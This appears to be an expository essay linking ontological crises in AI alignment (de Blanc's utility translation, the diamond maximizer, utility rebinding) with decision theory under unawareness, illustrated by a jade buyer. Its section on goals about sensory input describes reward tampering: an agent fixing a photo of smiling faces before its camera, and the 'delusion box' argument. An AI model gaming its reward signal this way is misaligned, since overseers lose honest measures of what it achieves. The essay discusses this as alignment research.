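# Ontological crises in AI alignment and the economic theory of unawareness

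## Uncertainty, unawareness and what a goal is about

An ontological crisis occurs when an agent defines its goal in terms of one model of the world, replaces that model with another, and can no longer tell what the goal refers to. This is a problem in AI alignment, the study of how to make artificial agents pursue the aims people intend for them, and Peter de Blanc described it under this name in 2011. Economists and philosophers had by then worked for some time on a related problem, how a rational person should revise her beliefs and choices when she discovers a possibility she had never thought of. They call her earlier condition unawareness.

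Both problems arise because theories of choice start with a list of the ways things might turn out. They assign probabilities and values to the items on that list, so anything missing from it has neither.

### The buyer's problem

An invented example, which later sections reuse with the same numbers, shows the parts of such a theory. A buyer who values jade can choose between a closed box and a sure payment. The box holds either jade or plain stone, and she cannot see which.

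Taking the box and taking the payment are her *acts*. Jade, plain stone and the money are the possible *consequences*. A *state* settles all the uncertainty that she considers. Her problem has two states, one in which the box holds jade and one in which it holds plain stone. An act assigns a consequence to each state. She gives the jade state a *probability* of 0.6 and the plain stone state 0.4. Her *utility function* assigns a number to each consequence according to how good it is for her, with jade at 1, plain stone at 0 and the payment at 0.5. She compares acts by their *expected utility*. To calculate it, she multiplies each state's probability by the utility of the act's consequence in that state, then adds the products.

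EU(act) = Σ P(state) × u(consequence of the act in that state)

| | Box holds jade (0.6) | Box holds plain stone (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the box | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Take the payment | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

She takes the box. A utility of 0.5 for the payment means that she would be indifferent between the money and a box with an even chance of jade. The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary. If she multiplied every utility by ten and added three, the box would score 9 and the payment 8, and she would still take the box.

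How states are defined matters once the list of them can grow. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) builds them from acts and consequences. A conceivable state is any way of matching each available act with one consequence, so with two acts and three consequences the jade buyer has 3² = 9 conceivable states. She takes only two of them seriously. The other seven include a state in which the box holds the money, which she can describe but rules out. None of the nine is a state in which the box holds a mineral she has never heard of.

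### World models and the reach of a utility function

An agent's *ontology*, or world model, is the set of things, states and relations it uses to describe the world. The buyer's ontology contains a box, jade, plain stone, money, and the relation of one thing being inside another. Her utility function takes its inputs from this set. It has three entries, and it assigns no number, not even a low one, to a fourth kind of thing. A person would probably like or dislike an unfamiliar stone on sight, but the buyer's utility function in the theory doesn't include that reaction.

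The economic and philosophical work mostly does not address this question. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, a book on reasoning with limited awareness, the philosophers Steele and Stefánsson explicitly take an agent's basic ends as given. The economist Schipper (2009), in *Awareness-Dependent Subjective Expected Utility*, is more cautious. He gives the agent a separate utility function for each level of awareness. These functions all agree if each is a rescaling of the others, as in the ten-times-plus-three example above, but he doubts that real people meet this condition except in rather special cases.

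### Zero probability and unawareness

*Unawareness* (Schipper, 2014) distinguishes lacking information, as when an agent doesn't know whether something is the case, from lacking a conception, as when she has never thought of it. Under ordinary risk, an agent conceives of every relevant contingency and can assign each a probability. Under what economists call ambiguity, she still conceives of them all but has trouble assigning the probabilities. An unaware agent cannot conceive of some of them.

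*Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) illustrates the last condition with a doctor fifty years earlier who was unaware of AIDS, in the sense that she did not foresee such a disease. If someone had asked her what AIDS was, she would have realized that she did not know, and the question would have ended her unawareness. Steele and Stefánsson define unawareness more broadly. They count an agent as aware of a possibility only if she could bring it into the decision at hand without further evidence or reflection, so absent-mindedness is also a form of unawareness. Their example is a conservationist who wonders whether an imported moth will eat an invasive cactus but never considers that the moth might become a pest itself.

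Being unaware of an event differs from assigning it a probability of zero, though neither leads an agent to prepare for it. Schipper devised a test that distinguishes the two by the agent's choices. A buyer wants a firm that may face a costly lawsuit, and can choose among three contracts that differ only in the fine print. Under contract 1 the buyer bears the cost of any lawsuit, so the firm is worth 80 to him if one comes and 100 if not. Under contract 2 the seller bears the cost, so the firm is worth 100 either way. Under contract 3 the seller also bears the cost, but the buyer must compensate the seller if no lawsuit comes, so the firm is worth 100 with a lawsuit and 80 without. The average values below follow from these payoffs.

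| Buyer's attitude to the lawsuit | Contract 1 | Contract 2 | Contract 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives it probability 0.3 | 94 | 100 | 86 |
| Gives it probability 0 | 100 | 100 | 80 |
| Gives it probability 1 | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| Has never thought of it | 100 | 100 | 100 |

A buyer who thinks the lawsuit is impossible is indifferent between contracts 1 and 2 but rejects contract 3, because he is certain he would have to pay the compensation. Only the unaware buyer is indifferent among all three. No probability assigned to the lawsuit can produce that indifference, since a lawsuit and its absence cannot both have probability zero.

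In the general version, an event is *null* for an agent if she does not care what her acts would bring her if it happened. She gives an event probability zero when the event is null for her and its complement is not. She is unaware of the event when both are null. Schipper (2025), in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, explains the difference in terms of betting. An agent who gives an event probability zero is certain it will not happen and would happily bet all her wealth against it. An agent who is unaware of the event has no such certainty, and her probability for it is undefined.

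A model that pools the states of every level of awareness in a single set, and gives probability zero to each state outside the agent's own level, predicts exactly the same choices as Schipper's theory. This lends some support to the suspicion among some readers that unawareness is only a new name for zero probability, and Schipper quotes a referee who raised it. Schipper objects that these zeros could never be the agent's own beliefs. Nobody can think "I give this probability zero because I am unaware of it", since having that thought requires awareness of the event.

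The test is hard to run, because offering someone a contract with a lawsuit clause may make him think of lawsuits. Schipper considers a modified setting in which acts can raise awareness in this way. An observer there might see a buyer prefer act A to B, B to C, and C to A. From this cycle, the observer could tell that the buyer had become aware of something new, but not what it was. An experimenter also can't test one person at every level of awareness, because she can mention a new event to him but can't reliably make him forget one.

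### Why a standard state space leaves no room for unawareness

Before 1998 several economists hoped to model unawareness without changing the usual framework, by letting agents reason badly about a single set of states. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini showed that this cannot work. An event, in their setting, is a set of states. For each event E they mark the states in which the agent knows E, written K(E), and the states in which she is unaware of it, written U(E). They then ask for very little:

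- If she is unaware of E, she does not know E, and she does not know that she does not know it (*plausibility*).
- She never knows, of a specific event, that she is unaware of it (*KU introspection*).
- If she is unaware of E, she is also unaware of being unaware of E (*AU introspection*).

To these they add a property that standard models of knowledge share, *necessitation*: the agent knows whatever is true in every state.

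Suppose that in some state she is unaware of E. By AU introspection, she is also unaware of U(E), the event that she is unaware of E. Plausibility then implies that she does not know that she does not know U(E). But by KU introspection she does not know U(E) in any state, so "she does not know U(E)" is true in every state. By necessitation, she must therefore know it, which is a contradiction. Hence she is not unaware of anything in any state.

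Without necessitation, an agent can be unaware of some events and still know others, as Dekel and colleagues showed with a three-state model. They still reject this approach, because someone who is aware of a claim should at least know a triviality about it, such as that the claim implies itself. In a standard model all trivialities are the same event, the set of all states, so even this modest requirement implies that an agent who is unaware of anything is unaware of everything and knows nothing.

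They trace the problem to using one set of states for both the analyst's and the agent's descriptions of how the world might be. An agent who has never thought of some possibility should have less detailed states than the analyst, in which that possibility is neither true nor false, so the two cannot share a single set.

Not everyone accepts that the theorem settles the matter. *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016) distinguishes three notions of awareness and concedes that standard models may fail for one of them, but finds no reason to think that they fail for the other two. Rathke's *On the state-space model of unawareness* (2023) keeps the standard framework but replaces necessitation with a revised property. If it also keeps the three conditions above, the revised property cannot require an agent to know the trivialities about what she is aware of, which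 is a real drawback.

Most later work instead gives up the single set of states. *Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) introduced a generalised model for several agents, and its developed form uses many state spaces, some richer than others. Each state in a richer space corresponds to one state in every poorer space below it, which describes the same situation in a smaller vocabulary. An agent's awareness depends on which space her beliefs are defined on. For the jade buyer, one space might contain the states "jade" and "plain stone", and a richer one "nephrite", "jadeite" and "plain stone", where nephrite and jadeite both correspond to "jade" in the poorer space. While her beliefs are defined on the poorer space, she has a probability of 0.6 for jade but no probability for either nephrite or its absence, which is Schipper's double null again.

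### Three discoveries about jade

The buyer will make three discoveries, each from the same starting point.

In one, she learns that the box might also contain a stone she had never heard of, which is neither jade nor what she meant by plain stone. A fair real example is maw-sit-sit, a mottled green rock from Burma. *Burmese Jade* (Hughes, Galibert and colleagues, 2000) calls it a "cousin" of jade and dates its first description to 1965. The buyer now needs a probability and a utility for the new stone, and she had neither before. Reverse Bayesianism, one proposal for the probabilities, keeps the old ratio of 0.6 to 0.4 between jade and plain stone, but it does not provide a utility for the new stone.

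In another, based on a real discovery, she learns that "jade" covers two minerals. The French mineralogist Alexis Damour analysed nephrite, the traditional Chinese carving stone, in 1846 and found it to be an amphibole, a calcium and magnesium silicate. In 1863 he analysed bright green jade and found a different substance, which he named jadeite. It is a sodium and aluminium silicate that mineralogists now class as a pyroxene. Accounts differ on what his samples were. Hughes and colleagues describe them as jades from Burma, while the American Museum of Natural History, in *"Jade" By Any Other Name*, says he analysed a Chinese carving. Hughes, Leelawatanasuk and colleagues (2012), in *Chinese Jade • Guangzhou Jade Market Puzzle*, connect the work with objects that reached Europe after British and French troops sacked Beijing's Summer Palace in 1860. The accounts are compatible if the carvings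 came from China and their stone from Burma.

The example simplifies the history in another way. Chinese buyers already knew that the Burmese stone was a different material from their own, and had a separate name, *feicui*, for its vivid green variety. Damour added the chemistry, and the people whose list of possibilities grew most were Europeans who had thought of jade as one material. The buyer in the example is in their position. She assigned a utility of 1 to "jade", and now has to decide whether to assign it to nephrite, jadeite or both.

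The remaining discovery changes more than Damour's did, since gemmologists still use "jade" for both stones. Suppose the buyer adopts a classification that records only which minerals a rock contains and in what proportions. Nothing in it corresponds to "jade". Hughes and colleagues (2000) report a standard under which a rock counts as jadeite jade only if jadeitic pyroxene makes up more than 90 to 95 per cent of it, and below that it is merely rich in jadeite. The pyroxene itself mixes by degrees with related minerals, and in some stones amphibole has partly replaced it. The buyer could choose a cutoff and call everything on one side of it jade, but the new classification gives her no reason to prefer one cutoff to another, and her utility function is not defined over proportions.

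## Ontological crises: when a goal loses its meaning

After her last discovery, the buyer still had a utility for jade, but her classification had no place for it. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) described the same problem in a machine. He was then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Programmers can write a utility function by hand only over a world model they understand. An agent that could never improve on that model would not be very capable, so they will want one that starts with their model and later upgrades or replaces it. The utility function may then depend on inputs that the new model doesn't supply.

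His example is an agent that models the world with classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on how atoms move, so the agent's utility does too. The agent then adopts a quantum model. Atoms are not basic in that model and may not appear in it at all. The agent can still predict what its actions will lead to, probably better than before, but it has no way to rank the results.

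### Goals about sensory input

An agent could avoid the crisis if its goal referred only to its own sensory inputs, because a camera delivers the same kind of signal whatever theory the agent uses to explain it. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, has such a goal. It considers every computable hypothesis about how its actions produce its inputs, and acts to maximize a reward signal among those inputs.

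De Blanc rejects this solution. The people who build an agent care about what it does to the world. A reward signal is only a proxy for that, and the agent may learn to manipulate it. In *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, Soares (2015) imagines an agent that earns rewards when its camera shows smiling human faces. A capable agent would very likely put a photograph of smiling faces in front of the camera and keep it there.

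Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, reports a more formal argument by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau. They imagine a "delusion box" that lets an agent rewrite its own observations to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Suppose the agent would earn 0.8 on average without the box, and let P be the probability it assigns to such a box existing. Trying the box is worth at least P, and ignoring it is worth at most 0.8P + (1 − P). Trying the box is therefore the better choice once P exceeds about 0.83, and the agent can raise P by exploring.

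Hibbard's remedy is an agent that learns a model of the world and calculates utility from the model. In his toy world, three hidden variables switch between true and false. The agent sees two of them and scores 1 whenever its action matches the third, which it must infer. Using the delusion box would blind it and make its inferences worse, so it leaves the box alone. But the programmers have to write the goal before the agent has learned anything, so they can only give it a description, such as "the variable that is not observed", to match against the model it learns. Hibbard grants that the description may match nothing in that model, or several things. An agent whose goal is about the world can therefore run into de Blanc's problem again.

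### Translating the utility function

De Blanc keeps the old utility function U and looks for a map φ from the states of the new model, O₁, to the states of the old model, O₀. Each new state gets the utility of the old state it maps to, so the new utility function is U∘φ (apply φ, then U). The map can involve probabilities. If it sends a new state to one old state with probability 0.7 and to another with probability 0.3, the new state's utility is the average of the two old utilities, weighted by those probabilities.

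He restricts himself to *finite-state models*, which have a finite number of hidden states. At each time step the agent acts, the world moves to a new state, and the agent gets a sensor reading that depends on the new state. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ holds the probabilities of moving from each state to each possible next state. A matrix A holds the probability of each reading in each state. Both models must have the same actions and the same possible readings.

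De Blanc wants φ to meet three conditions. It should depend only on the structure of the two models, so that renaming the states changes nothing. If the models are isomorphic (they have exactly the same structure), φ should pair up their states in a way that preserves that structure. If they are nearly isomorphic, φ should come close to doing so. He expects the last condition to matter in practice, because two models of the same reality should resemble each other.

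To measure closeness, he adds a second map, from old states to new ones. He writes it φ⁻¹, and this report writes it ψ because it need not be a true inverse. The idea comes from *bisimulation* in computer science, where each of two systems can stand in for the other. If we translate a state of the new model into the old model with φ, take an action there, and translate the result back with ψ, we should get something close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should also agree about sensor readings.

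His measure of disagreement is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is larger the worse a probability distribution q serves as a substitute for a distribution p:

D(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

It is zero when the two are identical and infinite when q rules out something that p allows. For matrices, D adds up the divergences of the columns, one for each state. De Blanc chooses φ and ψ to minimize

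Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ)

The T terms compare movements between states, and the A terms compare sensor readings. In each term, the model's own matrix counts as the truth and the translated matrix as the approximation. De Blanc's printed formula has an extra factor in both sensor terms that makes the matrices impossible to multiply, so the version above follows his description in words.

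### The corridor

An agent believes that it is in a corridor with four places. It can move left or right, and it stays where it is if it tries to move past an end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its utility is 1 at the right end and 0 anywhere else. Then it discovers that the corridor has five places. De Blanc's intuition is that it should still go to the right end. He allows that, at a stretch, it might stop one step short, since the corridor is longer than it expected.

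He searched for the maps with a hill-climbing program, which starts from random values and keeps making small changes that improve the score. The program stopped at several points that no small change could improve but that were not the best overall, so he ran it ten times and kept the best result. This is the φ it found, with the translated utilities in the last row.

| | New place 1 | New place 2 | New place 3 | New place 4 | New place 5 |
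|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old place 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old place 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old place 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old place 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each new end maps to the corresponding old end. The middle place has no counterpart, and the map divides it about equally between old places 2 and 3. Only the new right end maps to the old right end, so it alone has utility 1, as de Blanc hoped.

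The translation between the models is rougher than these utilities suggest. In the old model, a step right from place 2 always leads to place 3. If the agent translates old place 2 into the new model, takes the step there and translates back, it ends up at place 3 with a probability of only about 0.62, by de Blanc's figures. A round trip between the models returns every place in the old corridor to itself with a probability of at least 0.85, so de Blanc's remark that it nearly recovers the starting state is fair there. But the middle of the new corridor returns to itself with a probability of only 0.276, and is more likely to end up as either of its neighbours.

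### What the method does not consult

The corridor is an easy test, because the agent can see when it has reached its goal. A goal about sensory input, "see the right end", would have worked just as well after the discovery. If the agent had wanted old place 2 instead, the same map would have given utility 1 to new place 2, 0.503 to the middle place and 0 to the others. The agent would then be indifferent between standing in the middle and taking a roughly even gamble between new place 2 and a place with utility 0. Nobody chose this indifference, which results from how well two sets of matrices fit together.

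The quantity that de Blanc minimizes does not include the utility function U, so the jade buyer's preferences do not affect the choice of φ. Suppose her old model has two states, a box with jade and a box with plain stone. The contents never change, and when she looks she sees green for jade and grey for plain stone. Her new model has three states, nephrite, jadeite and plain stone, and both kinds of jade look green. The best φ sends nephrite and jadeite to jade, so each gets a utility of 1. She may be happy with that, but the method would still give jadeite a 1 if she would have cared only about nephrite had she known the difference.

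Now suppose the three states are jade, maw-sit-sit and plain stone, and that maw-sit-sit also looks green to her. The matrices and the map are the same as before, so maw-sit-sit, a stone she had never heard of, gets the full utility of jade. The method treats discovering a jade look-alike the same way as discovering a second kind of jade, although work on growing awareness treats them as different kinds of change.

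The problem is worse when her old model already contains two states that look alike. Suppose it distinguishes real jade, with utility 1, from a perfect imitation, with utility 0, and both look green and never change. Her new model has the same structure with different names. Two maps then fit perfectly, one pairing real jade with real jade and the other pairing it with the imitation. The hill-climbing program's starting point determines which map it finds, and if it finds the wrong one, she will assign utility 1 to imitations and 0 to real jade. She cannot use the names to choose between the maps, because de Blanc's first condition makes names irrelevant.

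A scratch test that gave different readings for the two stones would solve this, if both models included it. The method can separate two states only if they differ in how they look or in how they change. It would probably work for a temperature goal, since temperature affects thermometers and much else, but it might fail for a goal that depends on where a stone came from. Every translated utility is also an average of old ones, so the buyer could never value anything above jade or below plain stone.

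De Blanc describes the method as an ad hoc first step that covers only one class of models and is not feasible to compute for large ones. He leaves open what to do if the agent's sensors or motors change, if the two models use time steps of different lengths, or if the states are continuous, as the buyer's mineral proportions are. He also wonders whether to drop his distinction between uncertainty about which model is correct and uncertainty about which state the world is in. An agent could instead have one large model with utilities for some of its states, and generalize from those to the rest.

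For practical use, he imagines programmers specifying a whole family of models in advance and translating the utility function into each one before they switch the agent on. The agent would then be able to move between these models without a crisis. The plan does not help with a model that nobody thought to include.

### Ontological crises in people

De Blanc also suggests finding out how people reinterpret their values, since they go through such crises too. The usual example is a believer's loss of faith in God, which is a clear case in the entry *Ontological Crisis* on the online forum LessWrong. In *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, Pärnpuu (2016) describes a devout Christian who helps the poor, goes to church and chooses an occupation that the Bible approves of. When she comes to see the Bible as just a book, she may still want to help the poor and can justify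 this by appeal to decency or the common good.

This case differs somewhat from the temperature agent's. Both of her world models contain poor people, so the goal of helping them keeps its meaning and loses only its justification. She still understands the goal of obeying God, but nothing in her new model corresponds to God. This resembles another of Pärnpuu's cases, the goal of finding one's sister when one has no sister.

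In *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, Wei Dai (2012) doubts that loss of faith is an ontological crisis, or at least a severe one, because a world of gods, oneself, other people and inanimate matter is not very different from the same world without the gods. One reader objected that a believer might rank God's displeasure above every other evil, so that if she lost her faith, everything she used to ignore would suddenly matter. Dai questioned whether anyone has such preferences, given how often religious people break what they take to be God's commands.

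Dai's example of a severe crisis is a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. Its world model describes everyday objects, and its utility function takes a list of those objects as input. A prankster replaces the model with one from particle physics. The utility function no longer receives a list of everyday objects, so the program crashes.

Dai argues that people are in a similar position, because their everyday world models treat the self, other people and matter as basic. In such a model, pain is like a label attached to a person, and being selfish just means treating one object, oneself, differently from the rest. Physics contains neither the label nor the special object, so an artificial agent that modelled only particles would need a detailed description of itself before it could be selfish.

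People don't crash, and Dai thinks this is because they never make the switch. They keep the everyday model and consult physics only where it improves a prediction, so they don't have to decide which patterns of particles count as pain. Dai doubts this will work in a future where a person might have a vast number of copies or merge into a group mind. Evolution assembled human world models haphazardly, and there may be no principled way to translate the values that depend on them. In that case, Dai suggests, nihilism deserves more respect than it usually gets.

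Some readers thought this too gloomy. One pointed out that a person's senses and brain already turn the world into her everyday picture of it, and her values turn that picture into a judgement. Together, the two steps assign a value to the world itself, whatever it is made of. This is de Blanc's U∘φ with perception as the map φ, and it has the same weakness, since anything she perceives as jade counts as jade. Another reader asked for a serious problem that people face today, and someone answered with the question of when a fetus or baby becomes capable of pain that matters morally, and the same question about animals.

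### Ontology identification and the diamond maximizer

De Blanc's institute, MIRI, took up the problem under the name *ontology identification*, and the *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* lists it as an open technical problem. The problem is to find a goal's ontology within a given world model, and to determine which kinds of model make this possible. De Blanc had assumed two small models that a programmer could read. MIRI's version also covers a model that the agent has learned for itself, in a format nobody chose.

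The standard example is an agent that makes as much diamond as possible. *Diamond maximizer*, an article on Arbital, the reference site started by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky, defines the amount of diamond as the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. A carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons. The agent's utility is roughly the total time that carbon atoms spend bonded this way. The goal is deliberately simple, and the agent may have unlimited computing power, so a failure can't be due to the complexity of human values or a shortage of computation.

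Arbital's companion article on ontology identification, now on LessWrong, explains why AIXI is a poor starting point for such an agent. AIXI's hypotheses are arbitrary computer programs that predict its inputs. One of them may contain a detailed simulation of the world, including every diamond, but nobody knows what format the simulation uses or how to count the diamonds.

Suppose instead that the programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei, and that they allow only hypotheses in which the world consists of classical atoms. They can now write a program that counts diamonds. The agent then encounters evidence for quantum physics. The simplest hypothesis it can still consider is that the universe contains an enormous computer, made of atoms, which simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the agent's camera. The agent will try to maximize diamond in the universe outside that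 computer, but it is not obvious what it would do.

The agent would behave the same way if it believed in quantum worlds but gave them all the same utility. By Schipper's test, its choices are those of an agent that assigns quantum physics zero probability.

Common sense suggests that the agent should decide that carbon atoms were six-proton nuclei all along and keep pursuing the same goal. Arbital calls this step *utility rebinding*, and according to the article hosted on LessWrong, nobody had even a candidate formula for it. That seems to overlook de Blanc's formula, although it works only for small finite models. Soares describes de Blanc's paper as a preliminary examination of a problem that remains open, and alignment researchers have since proposed other approaches.

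Rebinding also involves decisions about value. Carbon-14 forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. Arbital's definition includes it, since it allows any number of neutrons, but programmers who had never heard of neutrons could not have considered whether to include it. The article compares this to deciding how much to care about chimpanzees. Once people think of a person as a combination of brain regions and mental abilities, they have to decide what they owe to a creature that has only some of them. The buyer faces a smaller decision of the same kind when she learns that jade is two minerals.

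A real agent would probably reach this point long before it discovered any new physics. It would think about wings when working on aerodynamics and atoms when working on chemistry, rather than model a whole aeroplane atom by atom. It might find a more efficient way to represent diamonds, and that would be enough to disconnect its goal from its model of the world. Telling the agent to ask its programmers whenever it is unsure how to reinterpret a goal might not help, because that instruction is also part of its goals. An agent that understood programmers as things made of carbon atoms might no longer be able to find them.

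## Three ways awareness can change

An agent that switches to a better way of representing diamonds changes its list of possibilities. A buyer who hears of a new kind of stone also changes hers, but her old possibilities stay much more intact. Research on *awareness growth*, which means conceiving of possibilities for the first time, usually deals with expansion and refinement. An ontological crisis typically involves a more drastic change, reconceptualization.

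### Expansion and refinement

Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, use an example to illustrate the two usual ways awareness can change. A cinema shows one foreign film each evening, and a filmgoer can't find out which without going. She thinks it will be a thriller or a comedy, in French or German. She may then realize that the film could be a drama. Or she may realize that her enjoyment will depend on how difficult the language is, since her French and German are poor.

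| What she has thought of | Possibilities | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Language and two genres | French thriller, French comedy, German thriller, German comedy | 4 |
| Drama as well | The same four, plus French drama and German drama | 6 |
| Difficulty as well, but not drama | Each of the original four, in an easy and a difficult version | 8 |

*Expansion* adds a possibility outside all the old ones, as drama does here. *Refinement* splits old possibilities into finer ones, as language difficulty does, but it need not split all of them. If only French films varied in difficulty, the German possibilities would not split, and she would have six in total, the same number as after thinking of drama. An agent can also expand and refine her possibilities at once.

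To tell the two apart formally, Steele and Stefánsson start from a list of simple claims, such as "French" and "thriller". Each possibility is an assignment of true or false to every claim. Four claims allow 2⁴ = 16 combinations, but the filmgoer keeps only the four she considers consistent, which excludes, for example, a film that is both French and German. The length of a possibility is the number of claims that are true in it, so "French thriller" has length 2 and "difficult French thriller" has length 3. When the number of possibilities grows, the change is a pure expansion if none of them gets longer and a pure refinement if some do.

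### Reconceptualization

Pettigrew writes in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?* that cases of awareness growth typically fall into these two groups. But some scientific discoveries lead to a *reconceptualization*, in which new possibilities replace the old ones and neither contain nor split them. For example, De Blanc's temperature agent replaces classical physics with quantum physics. A classical state gives every atom a definite position and velocity, but no quantum state gives a particle both at once. The classical states are therefore not among the quantum states, and the quantum states are not more detailed versions of the classical ones.

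The classical and quantum models are still related. One classical description of a warm gas approximates many quantum states, and a quantum particle with a spread-out position corresponds to a range of classical positions.

The economist Franz Dietrich allows for changes like this in a general framework that extends Leonard Savage's 1954 theory of expected utility to agents whose concepts change (*Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness*, 2018). He imagines an observer who knows every outcome and every state. The agent's own concepts group some of these together and may leave others out. Suppose a planner is choosing a site for a nuclear power plant on an island. If he does not foresee a tsunami, his awareness is not exhaustive. If he foresees a tsunami but does not distinguish between one from the east and one from the west, his awareness is not fine. An expansion would add the tsunami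 to his awareness, and a refinement would distinguish the two directions.

Dietrich also describes an agent who regroups outcomes. Of four outcomes, the agent at first treats two as one, recognizes a third and misses the fourth. Later he sorts all four into two groups, neither of which he had before. Dietrich notes that his rules for revising probabilities and utilities don't constrain this change, because they apply only to what survives a change. The observer can see how the old groups overlap with the new ones, but the agent can't compare them because he never had the list of all four outcomes.

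### How the old possibilities relate to the new

Ω₀ is the set of old possibilities, and Ω₁ is the set of new ones. In this notation, the jade buyer's three discoveries look like this.

| Change | Relation between the sets | The buyer's discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Expansion | Ω₀ is a proper subset of Ω₁ | She keeps jade and plain stone, and adds maw-sit-sit |
| Refinement | A projection π sends each member of Ω₁ to exactly one member of Ω₀, and some old member receives several | π sends nephrite and jadeite to jade, and plain stone to itself |
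| Reconceptualization | At best, a many-to-many relation or a table of probabilities | Mineral proportions replace jade and plain stone |

In the last row, neither the old description of a rock nor the new one determines the other. Rocks with many different compositions would once have counted as jade. A rock that is 92 per cent jadeitic pyroxene falls between the strictest and loosest cutoffs for jadeite jade, so the buyer might match it to jade with some probability. A rock that is half pyroxene may resemble neither of the things she used to have in mind.

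These relations determine which possibilities she can still evaluate with her old utility function. After a refinement, she can give every new possibility the utility of the old one it projects to. This is de Blanc's U∘φ with an ordinary function in place of his probabilities. She may want to revise these utilities, but they give her a starting point. After an expansion, the old possibilities keep their utilities, but the new ones have none. After a reconceptualization, she has to choose a relation before she can assign any utilities.

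### Counting states

Expansion and refinement can also follow from a change in the known acts or consequences. Karni and Vierø build states from these, so *n* acts and *m* consequences give *mⁿ* conceivable states. For example, two acts and two consequences give 2² = 4 states.

Suppose the agent discovers a third consequence. This is an expansion of the state space, from four states to 3² = 9. The four old states remain, and in each of the five new ones at least one act leads to the new consequence.

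If she instead discovers a third act, there are 2³ = 8 states, all of them new because each must also specify the new act's consequence. The old state in which both acts lead to consequence c₁ becomes an event containing two states, which differ only in whether the new act leads to c₁ or c₂. The projection π deletes the new act's entry and so maps both of these states back to the old one. Discovering an act therefore refines her states.

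The jade buyer starts with two acts, three consequences and nine states, which her discoveries change as follows.

| Discovery | Conceivable states | What happens to the old nine |
|---|---|---|
| The box may hold maw-sit-sit | 4² = 16 | All nine remain, and seven new ones join them |
| She could also buy a second box | 3³ = 27 | Each splits into three |
| Jade is either nephrite or jadeite | 4² = 16 | Four remain, four split in two, and one splits in four |

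The state that splits in four is the odd one in which both acts lead to jade. Discovering maw-sit-sit and discovering the two jades both leave her with sixteen states, so the number of states alone does not identify the kind of change. Karni and Vierø's theory covers the first two rows but not the last. As Dietrich points out, it lets an agent discover new consequences but holds fixed how finely she distinguishes the ones she has, so it does not cover Damour's discovery.

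Karni and Vierø also describe a kind of discovery that adds no conceivable states. On a Newtonian view, light from a moving flashlight should travel faster than light from a stationary one. Physicists could conceive of both travelling at the same speed but thought it impossible. When they learned otherwise, on Karni and Vierø's account, they gave positive probability to a state they had already conceived of but had assigned zero. Steele and Stefánsson treat the same episode as a case of expansion, because nineteenth-century physicists had never thought of special relativity. Both descriptions are reasonable, since physicists had already conceived of the speed but not the theory. The classification depends on whether the list of possibilities contains measurements or theories.

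### Are expansion and refinement really different?

The same ambiguity can arise within a single list of possibilities, as in a case that Pettigrew takes from the philosopher Anna Mahtani. A guest staying with her friend Bob hears someone singing in the shower. She thinks it must be Bob, who is a tenant, or the landlord. Then she realizes that there may be another tenant. She had in mind both the pair "Bob" and "the landlord" and the pair "a tenant" and "the landlord". Her realization is an expansion of the first pair but a refinement of the second, because "a tenant" has split into Bob and someone else.

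De Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, argues that all awareness growth is refinement. In her example, someone who has never heard of short stories receives a wrapped book and wonders whether it is a novel or a collection of poems. De Canson starts from orthodox Bayesianism, on which probabilities cover everything that is possible, and learning a new word does not change what is possible. Anyone who can think "it is a novel or poems" can also think "it is neither", a leftover possibility called a *catch-all*. When the recipient hears of short stories, she splits "neither" into "short stories" and "something else still". On this view, awareness growth is an increased ability to tell possibilities apart, whether prose poems from verse or short stories from everything else.

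For the jade buyer, maw-sit-sit counts as an expansion only because the example stipulates that her term "plain stone" did not cover it. If "plain stone" had meant "anything but jade", it would have included maw-sit-sit all along.

Critics of the catch-all often object that nobody can sensibly give a probability to a possibility whose content she can't describe. De Canson's reply is persuasive. If the recipient knows that her friend loves experimental literature, she may have good reason to think the book is probably neither a novel nor poems. A physicist who remembers how many theories his predecessors abandoned may likewise doubt that the true one is among those he can name.

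Steele and Stefánsson raise a different objection, that an agent can't understand "everything else" without some grasp of the set of all possibilities, which an unaware agent lacks. They concede that people sometimes entertain vague possibilities of this form, and their model allows for it. But they doubt that rationality always requires it, and they don't want to build that requirement into the model. They therefore hold that growing awareness replaces the whole possibility space. In their model a possibility assigns true or false to every claim on the list, so adding a claim makes every possibility, strictly speaking, a new object. "Thriller" is still the same claim after the filmgoer thinks of language difficulty, but it now corresponds to a different set of possibilities.

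De Canson suggests that they might happily accept her view if she convinced them about catch-alls, since they call the alternative "far more elegant" than their own. In their paper, though, that phrase is part of an objection that they go on to answer. They do grant that catch-alls have the generality they are looking for, but her reply about probabilities does not address their doubt about what rationality requires.

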